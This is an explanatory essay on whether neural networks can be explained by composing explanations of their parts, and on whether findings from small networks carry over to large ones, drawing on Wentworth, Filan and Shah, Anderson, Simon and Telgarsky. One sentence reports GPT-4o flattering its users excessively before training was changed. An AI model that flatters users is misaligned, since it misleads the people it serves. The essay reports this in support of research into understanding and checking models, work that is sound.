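# Explaining neural networks by composing their parts, and whether findings from small networks hold for large ones

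## Parts, chains and what counts as an explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a sentence, and puts out other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. People choose the form of the function and a procedure for adjusting the constants, but nobody designs the resulting computation. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks.

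A network is also a composition, or chain, of much simpler functions, each taking the output of the one before as its input. This suggests that we could explain a network too large to understand all at once by explaining small pieces and then joining the explanations. A composable explanation is an explanation of the whole network that follows from explanations of its parts and a description of how the parts connect. Researchers disagree about whether large trained networks have composable explanations, and about how far findings from small networks apply to large ones.

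### A network small enough to work through

A network with L layers has the form

f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …), or f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁ for short.

Each f_i is a layer made up of units, or neurons. Each unit outputs one number, called its activation, for a given input. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a constant called a weight, adds the products and another constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear step, a chain of layers could compute nothing more than a single linear function, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear.

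The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example with three inputs x, y and z, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the target "if x then y else z". Two units between input and output are enough:

h₁ = relu(x + y − 1)
h₂ = relu(−x + z)
output = sigmoid(−5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. h₁ is 1 only when x and y are both true, h₂ is 1 only when x is false and z is true, and the output is close to 1 if either h₁ or h₂ is 1. This description is already a composable explanation, because it has a phrase for each unit and a phrase for the connection, and the behaviour of the whole network follows from these phrases with an error of about 0.7%.

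A person picked those weights. Training starts instead from random weights, compares the output with the right answer on examples, and shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After 10,000 passes through the data, one training run left the same two-unit network with these values:

h₁ = relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

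This network computes the target to within 1%, but the chapter calls it difficult to explain even at this scale and adds that other runs can give quite different weights. Still, it has only eight possible inputs, so we can interpret it by tabulating them. The constant 4.95 makes the output true by default. The unit h₁ is positive except when x is false and z is true, and its negative outgoing weight switches the output off. The unit h₂ is large only when x and y are both true, and it switches the output back on. So h₁ works as a veto, but a list of the inputs that activate it would not show this, because the effect depends on the sign of its outgoing weight.

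Ablation tests such a reading by removing or replacing a part's output and seeing what changes. Holding h₂ at zero makes the trained network go wrong on exactly the two inputs where x and y are both true. Holding h₁ at zero makes it answer "true" for every input.

### Transformers

Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and maintains a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's: in "Anna lost her keys", a head might copy information about "Anna" to the position of "her". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network of the kind described above, and it transforms the stream at each position separately. Given a stream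 that represents "Eiffel Tower", for instance, an MLP might add information about Paris. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k(h_{k−1}) + MLP_k(h′_k)), summed over k = 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the initial encoding, Attn_k is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and h′_k is the stream just after those heads have added to it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this additive structure. Heads in the same layer run independently and their outputs are added together, which makes it easier to explain a model part by part. But it is easy to read too much into this additivity, because each term is computed from the stream that all the earlier layers produced. Removing an early term therefore changes the later ones too.

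The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. Whatever passes between one part and the next (the interface) has to fit into the stream's limited dimensions.

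### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (a fixed pattern across many units) but sometimes as a single unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the image region it covers and car windows at the top. The wheel, window and car features, together with the weights that connect them, form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable computation.

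One layer later, InceptionV1 has no pure car detector. It spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic, and they make part-by-part explanation harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight serves 25 pairings of meanings.

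The proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, because a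 space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), what matters is whether a feature's value can still be read back despite the interference.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

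### Three claims that get run together

Someone who calls neural networks compositional may mean only that they consist of parts. This is true by construction, and the formula f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁ expresses nothing more. The fact that a network has parts has no consequences for explanation. A complete list of the weights also divides into parts and predicts every output exactly, but nobody would learn much from reading it.

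A much stronger claim is that an explanation of the whole network follows from explanations of its parts and a description of how they connect. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Researchers usually pursue this by breaking the network into parts, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions.

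In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to be short and to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Formally, a description of a part is good enough if someone could use it to rebuild the part to within a tolerance ε. "A mathematical function" correctly describes any part but fails this test because it is too vague to rebuild the part from. The full list of weights passes but is too long. If ε is zero, the rebuilt parts chain into an exact copy of the network. Otherwise, later layers can shrink or magnify the errors of earlier ones, so the accuracy of the separate descriptions isn't enough to determine the accuracy of the combined one.

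One way this can go wrong is to divide the network in the wrong places. Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious units, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that they often don't match functional roles. Gauderis and colleagues add that some circuits run across layers, and that a computation spread over several layers can be flattened into fewer, so a boundary between layers may be an accident of implementation. If the network is divided badly, the descriptions of its parts can all be correct and still be uninformative about the whole.

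An explanation can also fail by leaving out how the parts are connected. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) describes a hypothetical medical model in which one part computes a risk factor from age and another from blood pressure. If the factors are 2 and 3, the result is 5 if the model adds them and 6 if it multiplies them, and it may be something else if there is an interaction term. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) illustrates a related point outside neural networks. Even when a whole is just its parts laid end to end, combining the parts can change the best account of their structure. Sceptics think that failures like these are normal in large networks.

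The remaining claim is that what researchers see in a small network also holds in a large one. A small network here is one with few layers and parameters, trained on its own, unlike a part of a large network, which is trained together with the other parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, their example of a large model, has 96 layers and includes MLPs. They hoped that the patterns they found, such as induction heads (attention heads that help continue a sequence that has occurred before), would also appear in large models, but left testing this to later work. In the superposition study, Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Olah's group found curve detectors in four image classifiers, but all four were full-scale models, and the group described its evidence as anecdotal.

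Whether findings from small networks transfer to a large one and whether the large one can be explained by composing its parts are separate questions. A large network could contain every mechanism known from small ones along with many others, so an explanation composed from the known mechanisms would be badly incomplete. Or it could divide cleanly into parts that no small network ever develops. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses the philosopher Prasetya's argument that each trained network needs its own enormously complex derivation and does not draw on a few reusable patterns. If that is right, little will transfer. The paper grants that some networks do arrive at simple structures that apply across their whole domain.

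### Two kinds of chaining

Layers inside one network form a chain, and so do separately trained networks joined output to input. The difference lies in how the links came to fit together. For a weight w in layer j, training computes

∂error/∂w = error′(v_L) · f_L′(v_{L−1}) · … · f_{j+1}′(v_j) · ∂f_j(v_{j−1})/∂w,

where v_i is the output of layer i. Every layer after j appears in the product, so the change to w depends on what all of those layers currently do with layer j's output. No layer has a target of its own. This is end-to-end training, and it puts no pressure on the interface to take a form that people can read. In a transformer, rotating the residual stream together with every matrix that touches it leaves the behaviour exactly as it was, so the individual coordinates of the stream have no fixed meaning.

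Some chains join networks that were trained separately, such as a speech recogniser that passes its transcript to a translation system. Each network had its own objective, and the transcript is ordinary text, so an engineer can check either network without the other. The inside of each network is still as hard to explain as it would be alone. Success with this kind of chain is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for layers trained together.

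### Size and depth

Size is the number of parameters (weights and biases), and depth is the number of layers in the chain. They often increase together, but not always. The textbook chapter also trains a network to recognise handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one intermediate layer of 512 units and 10 outputs, which gives it a depth of two and 407,050 parameters. Replacing the intermediate layer with ten layers of 32 units each raises the depth to eleven but reduces the parameter count to 34,954.

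Most of the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in both depth and size. For example, the two-layer transformers studied by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues are shallower and smaller than GPT-3, and they also lack MLPs. If a finding holds in the small models but fails in the large one, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible.

### Why deep networks can learn, and what one of them does

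Composition also has a place in theories of why deep networks work. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that deep networks can efficiently approximate any function that breaks down into a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. This class includes every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or which weights a particular network ended up with. It applies equally to the two networks for "if x then y else z", which have the same layout and compute the same function to within about 1%. Yet h₁ detects that x and y are both true in one network and acts as a veto in the other. An explanation of the trained network has to identify which role h₁ plays, and the theorem can't be used to determine that.

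## The argument that understanding the parts is not enough

In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), argued that understanding does not compose, meaning that someone can understand the parts of a system and how they fit together without understanding the whole. He used his own knowledge as an example. He understands transistors well enough for digital electronics, and he knows how to wire them into a processor and a memory. He can write machine code for that processor, a compiler that translates a language such as Python into machine code, and a Python program that trains and runs a neural network. He understands the pieces and how they fit together at every step, but he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network.

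### What the transistor example proves

The example refutes the general rule that anyone who understands a system's parts and their connections also understands the system. It doesn't support the opposite rule, that nobody can ever understand a system through its parts. The same transistors also run payroll programs, which programmers can explain function by function, so something other than the transistors must make the trained network harder to understand than a payroll program.

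The premise about connections is also ambiguous. Wentworth knows how the transistors connect and how the training program works. But training completely changes the network's behaviour without changing the chip's wiring, because the behaviour depends on weights stored in memory. If "understanding the connections" only means being able to look up any weight, Wentworth understands them and his example stands. If it means having a usable description of what the weights do, he doesn't understand them, and the example shows only that a composable explanation is incomplete without a description of the connections.

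Wentworth would probably not object to this. He called getting from understood parts to an understood whole the central problem, and said it was hard and unsolved. He granted that nobody expects knowledge of transistors to explain a neural network. He was criticizing plans he heard from interpretability researchers, such as hiring ten thousand people to interpret one small circuit each. The more pieces such a plan has, the more of the work lies in joining them. Ten thousand circuits form almost 50 million pairs, and nobody in the plan is assigned to study them.

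He made the same point about supervision. Someone could watch a single logic gate while a program runs and check that it does nothing suspicious. Checking every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously, because the gates work correctly in both harmful and harmless programs.

### Systems that people compose on purpose

One commenter replied that supporters of such plans already accept Wentworth's conclusion, and believe people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable whole. People already do this, the commenter argued, with semiconductor factories of billions of components, military operations of millions of soldiers, and the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), which has tens of millions of lines of code. The commenter saw combining the pieces as more a matter of engineering than of research, and thought the real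 problem was that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

Another commenter doubted that people understand these examples so well. We have high-level accounts of them, but these don't support firm guarantees, and a high-level account can be trivial. For example, "it learns" is true of every trained network. The commenter seems right about guarantees, since operating systems contain bugs that nobody has found. Still, when a kernel bug appears, developers can usually trace it to particular lines and fix it, which nobody can do for most faults in a language model.

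They can do this largely because of interfaces. A kernel developer doesn't have to think about transistors, because the processor has an instruction set, a published list of operations with specified effects. *It's All About Interfaces* describes the instruction set of modern Intel chips as nearly leak-proof about a program's results but very leaky about speed. So a developer can ignore billions of transistors when predicting what a program will output, but not when predicting exactly how long it will take.

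An interface can also work without looking sensible. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* has an example with two electronic components in a row. At the input, 0 to 1.2 volts stands for a logical 0 and 3.5 to 5 volts for a logical 1, with no guarantee about other voltages. On the wire between the components, voltages below 0.5 and above 4.6 both stand for 0, and voltages in the middle stand for 1. The chain works if both components follow this code, and an engineer who has a table of the code can design or check either component alone. Someone without the table who assumed that a high voltage means 1 would misread the wire. End-to-end training also settles on some code between one layer and the next, but it doesn't produce a table of that code.

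Another commenter thought Wentworth's argument was obviously right for enormous numbers of parts but less clear for moderate numbers, where much depends on how good the interfaces are and how few odd interactions they allow. The commenter suggested that people who are optimistic about splitting a hard task among many helpers tend to regard natural language as a good interface. Wentworth accepted the summary but called natural language obviously leaky and lossy. He wrote that people seldom disagree about what "tree" means, but a client often fails to tell a seller what they want. A transcript passed from a speech recogniser to a translation system has a similar weakness. Anyone can read it, but it leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, and checking the translation system cannot recover it.

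### What it would cost to understand a trained network

A dispute in 2020 concerned how much effort this kind of understanding takes. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student, wanted developers to understand a network's mechanism so that they could tell before using it whether it might cause a catastrophe. His main critic appears to have been Rohin Shah, because the critic's objection also appeared as the editor's opinion in Shah's weekly research digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*.

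Shah began with the example of a laptop, which he didn't think he understood mechanistically despite years of training in computer science. Engineers design laptops to be understandable, humanity as a whole understands them, and good teaching materials exist, but neural networks have none of these advantages. Filan answered that no single person has to understand everything. It would be enough for the developers together to understand the intermediate subsystems and how these combine, and to treat lower-level faults as a small random error rate. By that standard, the companies that make laptops understand them. Shah agreed and withdrew the example, which he had meant only to illustrate that the task is hard.

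They also disagreed about how the work of understanding a network grows with its size. In Shah's best case, the network divides neatly into modules and the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. He thought faster growth more likely, because people might find it hard to recognise the modules even where they exist. If understanding a network with N parameters takes work proportional to N^a, and training it takes compute proportional to N^b, the ratio of work to compute grows as N^(a−b). Faster growth means that a is greater than 1, but Filan pointed out that b is too. According to a study of language models, training error falls as C^(−0.05) when only the amount of compute, C, limits it, and as N^(−0.08) when only size does. Setting the two equal gives C = N^1.6, so b would be 1.6. Filan wasn't sure that setting them equal was legitimate, but Shah found the result reasonable.

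With that exponent, a network ten times as large costs about 40 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding is proportional to size, it rises tenfold and becomes a smaller share of the total. If it grows with the square of size, as it might when every part can interact with every other, it rises a hundredfold, and its ratio to the training cost becomes about two and a half times as large. So growth somewhat faster than linear would not by itself defeat Filan's proposal.

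The starting ratio between the cost of understanding a network and the cost of training it was a bigger problem. Shah put the cost of training an image classifier at about $50. He guessed that researchers had spent around ten person-years on understanding one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. He then raised the training cost by at most a factor of two for the researchers' time, another two for tuning the training settings, and perhaps ten for collecting the data, which still leaves a ratio of 1,250. Filan had already conceded that even a hundredfold cost would probably be too much.

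The estimate is rough, as Shah said. It also counts the cost of inventing the methods towards a single network, and Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper because the first had taught researchers what to look for. But the $2.5 million had not bought a complete explanation. Shah thought the researchers were "maybe getting close" to something like a mechanistic understanding. The figure covers only human labour, so automating the work would change it.

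Filan also argued that specialists could understand a whole network by composing explanations of its modules. Specialists usually know what the inputs to their systems mean. If they understand the first modules, they can understand those modules' outputs in terms of the inputs, and these outputs are the inputs to the next modules. Repeating this step should take them through the whole network, but it may fail because people may have no concept for what a module outputs. Shah expected this to happen soonest in fields such as protein folding, where networks overtake people early and human intuition about the data is poor. He also warned that every simplified description misses some details, so a combination of them could hide a dangerous fault. Filan suggested retraining each module to match its description more closely. He hoped that if people did this separately for each module, the remaining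 errors would be unrelated and would lower the network's performance without causing a disaster.

The disagreement was partly about two different projects. A third participant had objected that engineers developed laptops over many years and understood each stage before building the next. Shah replied that this would work for neural networks if developers trained a few small modules, understood them, built larger modules from them and continued in this way, but that they would probably lose to competitors who train everything together. He had taken Filan to be proposing to train a network end to end, with some encouragement to develop modules, and explain it afterwards. This is like receiving a laptop before anyone has ever made one. Shah's examples of successful composition, and those of Wentworth's commenters, all belong to the first project, so they are poor evidence about the second,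 which is the one that matters for the large networks now in use.

Shah mentioned a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network end to end, work out what its modules do, and use those modules in training a more capable one. This would spread the work over several generations of networks, though someone would still have to explain the first one.

### Properties that a small network does not have

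So far the question has been whether we can explain a whole network from its parts. A stronger objection is that the properties we care about don't exist in small networks at all.

The classic statement of this idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen flips through the base and back some 30 billion times a second, so in its stable states the molecule has no "up" or "down". In heavier molecules of the same shape the flipping is much slower, and in large ones it practically stops. Sugar molecules from living things are left- or right-handed and stay that way, although the laws that govern them favor neither hand.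 A chemist who knew only ammonia would have no reason to expect permanent handedness.

However, Anderson's argument is mainly against building up from the parts, which he thought was almost hopeless. He thought that taking a whole apart could be very fruitful. Physicists knew the basic laws behind superconductivity by the late 1920s but didn't explain it until 1957, even though they could observe it throughout. For neural networks, his argument is a reason to doubt that we can predict a large network from small ones, but a much weaker objection to dissecting the large network itself, where the property to be explained already exists.

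*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) applies the idea to AI, describing large models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear at a certain level of complexity and are absent from a smaller number of identical components. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules and psychologists seldom count neurons, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also start at a higher level. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and changes those patterns to control a model's behaviour.

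If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about emergence, it undermines research on small networks as a guide to large ones. But a large model could still be explained by composing its parts. Three cars on a road don't make a traffic jam, yet we can explain a jam from the way each driver brakes and the distances between cars. Hendrycks and Hiscott need their other arguments to show that large models can't be explained this way.

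One argument from critics is based on file sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. Summarizing the model in a paragraph would therefore shrink it by a factor of more than a billion. If a paragraph could replace the model, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. The summary would also leave out many of the rare cases for which no simple rule works, and these are often the dangerous ones.

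This argument is convincing about a single short summary of everything a model does, but explanations can take other forms. No one can hold an operating system's source code in their head, yet developers understand the part they are working on because they can look up what it exchanges with the rest. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that covers 99% of inputs may be good science and still be useless for ruling out a catastrophe.

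They also cite earlier findings. Removing whole layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour largely intact, which they take as a sign that we learn less from studying components in isolation than from studying how they are organised. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry it out. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, the same components did worse, so other parts of the model must also be involved. These findings show how partial many explanations are, but not that a fuller explanation is impossible. The finding about layers also makes ablation harder to interpret, because a layer may have been doing something even if removing it changes little, since other layers can cover for it.

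### The reply from biology

Philosophers have defended the opposite view by comparing networks to organisms. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI. This means using a different explanation method for each context, not dividing a network into parts. For example, one method highlights the features behind a single classification, and another tells a rejected applicant what to change. Kästner and Crook argue that such results, however many people collect, don't explain how the system works as a whole.

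Kästner and Crook recommend three activities from the life sciences for explaining neural networks. Researchers break a capacity into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localization), and build the system up again from what they learned (recomposition). Their main example is the curve detectors that Olah's group found in InceptionV1. The circuit covers five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. It first detects small oriented patterns, then combines these into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The group checked that the detectors respond to curves of any colour or fill, and not just to certain curved objects. One member then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the description of the circuit. The new network responded to the same images very much as the original did.

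This is some of the best evidence for composable explanation in a trained network, because the recomposition tests the descriptions of both the parts and their connections. It also shows that a large number of parameters doesn't rule out a short explanation. But detecting curves is an early step in vision, and people already had the concepts to describe it. The example also comes from a full-scale classifier, so it supports taking large networks apart but isn't evidence about whether small networks resemble them.

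Kästner and Crook answer sceptics who point to size by arguing that researchers need not examine all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, because patterns recur and an abstract description is often enough. If the right concepts are missing, scientists can invent them, as biologists have often done. Kästner and Crook respond to the objection that biologists don't understand the brain either by pointing out that researchers know every weight in a network and its training data, and can run any experiment with full access to the results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a similar answer to the claim that faithful explanations become uselessly complex as systems grow. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things.

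But Wentworth had complete access, and it didn't give him an explanation. Complete access makes experiments easier than they are in neuroscience, but that helps only if there is a reasonably simple structure to find. Potts concedes that current approaches may not succeed and that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer so far. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, they didn't use circuit analysis.

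Another objection applies even if we understand the network perfectly. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the interaction between an AI agent and its surroundings may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out the outcome without running the whole process. Coarser models, which ignore fine detail, would then be more likely to make sound predictions. This would limit the uses of any explanation. But we can understand the rules by which a chess program chooses its moves without being able to predict a whole game, and those rules are enough for some purposes, such as checking whether the program ever considers illegal moves.

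### Strong and weak interactions

Herbert Simon argued that whether a complex system can be understood through its parts depends on how strongly the parts interact. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), he called a system near-decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

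A small version can be worked out exactly. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Inside a room, heat flows between the cubicles at a rate of a times the difference in temperature. One cubicle in each room also touches the dividing wall, through which heat flows at a much lower rate b:

T₁′ = a(T₂ − T₁)
T₂′ = a(T₁ − T₂) + b(T₃ − T₂)

The equations for the other room mirror these. The difference between two cubicles in one room shrinks at a rate of about 2a, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at a rate of about b. If a is 1 per hour and b is 0.01 per hour, the first difference halves in about 20 minutes and the second in about three days. Someone predicting temperatures in one room can therefore ignore the other room over the next hour, but over the next week has to include it, though only its average temperature. In Simon's terms, the parts are almost independent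 in the short run, and in the long run each depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others.

Simon thought that evolution and human design tend to produce such systems, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches from 1,000 pieces, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the maker has to put it down. One maker builds stable units of ten pieces, then joins these ten at a time. The other adds all 1,000 pieces in a single run. With a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, the first maker finishes about nine in ten of his ten-piece units, while the second completes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts.

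It isn't clear that this reasoning extends to end-to-end training. Training doesn't assemble a network piece by piece, and interrupting it does no damage because the partly trained weights keep their values. Trained networks may still be near-decomposable, but Simon's story gives us no particular reason to expect it. He also allowed that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that aren't near-decomposable.

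Superposition gives a further reason to ask whether understanding the parts is enough. When features share dimensions, the weights between layers contain both useful connections and unintended ones between overlapping features, called interference weights. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggest that whether we can explain a whole network may depend on whether we can ignore these weights. They think interference probably matters much less than the real connections, but they aren't fully convinced. Although each unintended connection is weak, many together can have a large effect. If 10,000 of them are active at once, each contributing 0.01 with a random sign, their sum is typically about 1, as much as one strong connection. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 100.

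### Four conditions for composition to explain

If people had accurate explanations of every part of a network, four further conditions would let them combine those explanations into an explanation of the whole. Engineers make sure these conditions hold when they design a computer, but people studying a network that someone else has trained end to end have to find out whether each one holds.

To explain a network by its parts, each part has to behave the same way inside the network as it does when researchers study it alone. Transistors do this as long as the voltages stay within their limits. The components in Chinchilla behaved somewhat differently when the task format changed. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, which Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different set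 of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the neuron seemed to respond to something else. A description that holds only for the inputs in the study is of little use for predicting what a part does when it receives other inputs from its neighbours. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger because Olah's group deliberately varied the inputs.

To explain a network by composing its parts, people need the interface between the parts to be small, and they need to know what the signals in it mean. A small interface limits how many ways one part can affect another, but its signals can still be hard to interpret, as when a single wire carries voltages in an unfamiliar code. The residual stream of a transformer is narrow, but every later layer can read all of it, and nobody has a complete list of the features it contains.

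Descriptions of the parts can be combined into an explanation of the whole network only if mistakes in describing one part do not grow as they pass through the later ones. The gates in a digital circuit turn any acceptable voltage into a cleaner one, so small errors disappear at each step. Training does not guarantee this in a neural network, so Filan's hope that errors in separate modules would stay unrelated and harmless needs testing in each case.

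Finally, the description of the wiring has to be short. The curve circuit has a short description because many of its neurons do the same job at different angles, so a single rule covers their connections. Some training methods try to make wiring easier to describe by forcing most weights to zero. Without some such regularity, even with a correct account of each of ten thousand circuits, someone would still have to work through the 50 million pairs of circuits.

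## What a chain of simple networks can do that no single link can

Mistakes in the early links of a chain can grow in the later ones, and a chain can also do things that none of its links does alone. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show both. For inputs from 0 to 1,

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

doubles x up to 1/2 and then comes back down as 2 − 2x. The graph is a tent with two straight sides and a peak of height 1 in the middle, and mathematicians call the function the tent map.

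### Folding the interval

Suppose the output of T goes into a second copy of T. As x rises from 0 to 1/2, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a tent. As x rises from 1/2 to 1, the first copy's output falls from 1 to 0, and the second copy traces the tent again in reverse. T(T(x)) therefore consists of two tents side by side, each half as wide as the original: 4x up to 1/4, 2 − 4x up to 1/2, 4x − 2 up to 3/4, and 4 − 4x up to 1. A third copy doubles the number of tents to four, with peaks at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

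| Links (k) | Units in the chain | Straight pieces | Peaks | Slopes | Minimum units in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | ±2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | ±4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | ±8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 512 | ±1,024 | 1,023 |

The last column follows from counting bends. A network with one hidden layer only adds up the outputs of its units, and each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point at most. A graph with 2^k straight pieces has 2^k − 1 bends, so it needs at least that many units. 2^k units are enough, since the extra one can set the slope at the start. A single hidden layer would therefore need about a thousand units to produce the same graph as a chain of ten links with two units each.

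Telgarsky (2015) proved the general rule in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*: if *f* has *a* straight pieces and *g* has *b*, then *f* + *g* has at most *a* + *b* pieces, while *f*(*g*(*x*)) can have up to *a*·*b*. Composition can produce this many because the output of *g* moves steadily through a range of values along each of its pieces, and that range can cross every piece of *f*.

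Whether one link's output crosses the next link's bends depends on the range of that output. Halving the outgoing weights of the tent map gives S(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1/2), which has the same layout and the same number of pieces but a peak of only 1/2. The next copy of S bends at 1/2, and since its input never exceeds 1/2, it uses only the piece to the left of the bend, where S(x) = x. So S(S(x)) = S(x), and a chain of a thousand copies still has two pieces. To predict what either chain does, we have to compare the range of each link's output with the point where the next link bends.

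Someone who knows T and its output range can derive the sawtooth's 1,024 pieces in a few lines, even though nobody could find them by inspecting one link. The sawtooth therefore has a composable explanation. The derivation is short because all the links are identical. With ten different links, we would have to work out the range and the bends again at every step.

### Depth separation

Counting pieces shows that a single layer of 500 units can't reproduce the ten-link sawtooth exactly, but not how close it can come. Telgarsky ruled out a close match using a classification problem in which 2^k evenly spaced points have alternating labels (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). A chain with 2k layers of two units each labels every point correctly. For k = 43, the chain has 86 layers and 172 units, while any network with two layers of 524,288 units each gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

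The best-known version of the result comes from Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every positive integer k and any number of inputs, there is a function f that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every ReLU network g with at most k layers and at most 2^k units satisfies

∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx ≥ 1/64,

where the integral averages the difference over all inputs between 0 and 1.

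The function f applies the tent map k³ + 4 times in a row, starting with the first input. Its graph has 2^(k³+4) + 1 stretches that alternate between lying above and below the level 1/2. The upper bound on how many such stretches a network can have contains the number of layers as an exponent and the number of units only in the base. A network g within the theorem's limits has at most 2^(k³+2) stretches, about a quarter as many as f. Therefore, g must stay on the opposite side of 1/2 from f throughout at least about a quarter of f's stretches, and the total area between the two graphs is at least 1/64.

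The theorem is weak when k is small. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024 units. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and the theorem rules out networks of up to 20 layers even if they have a million units.

The theorem also concerns very special functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which states the theorem slightly differently, stresses that it proves an exponential advantage of depth for some explicit functions. Telgarsky showed that such functions are rare. If someone labels roughly k⁹ points at random, the deep network will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong, even with the best choice of weights.

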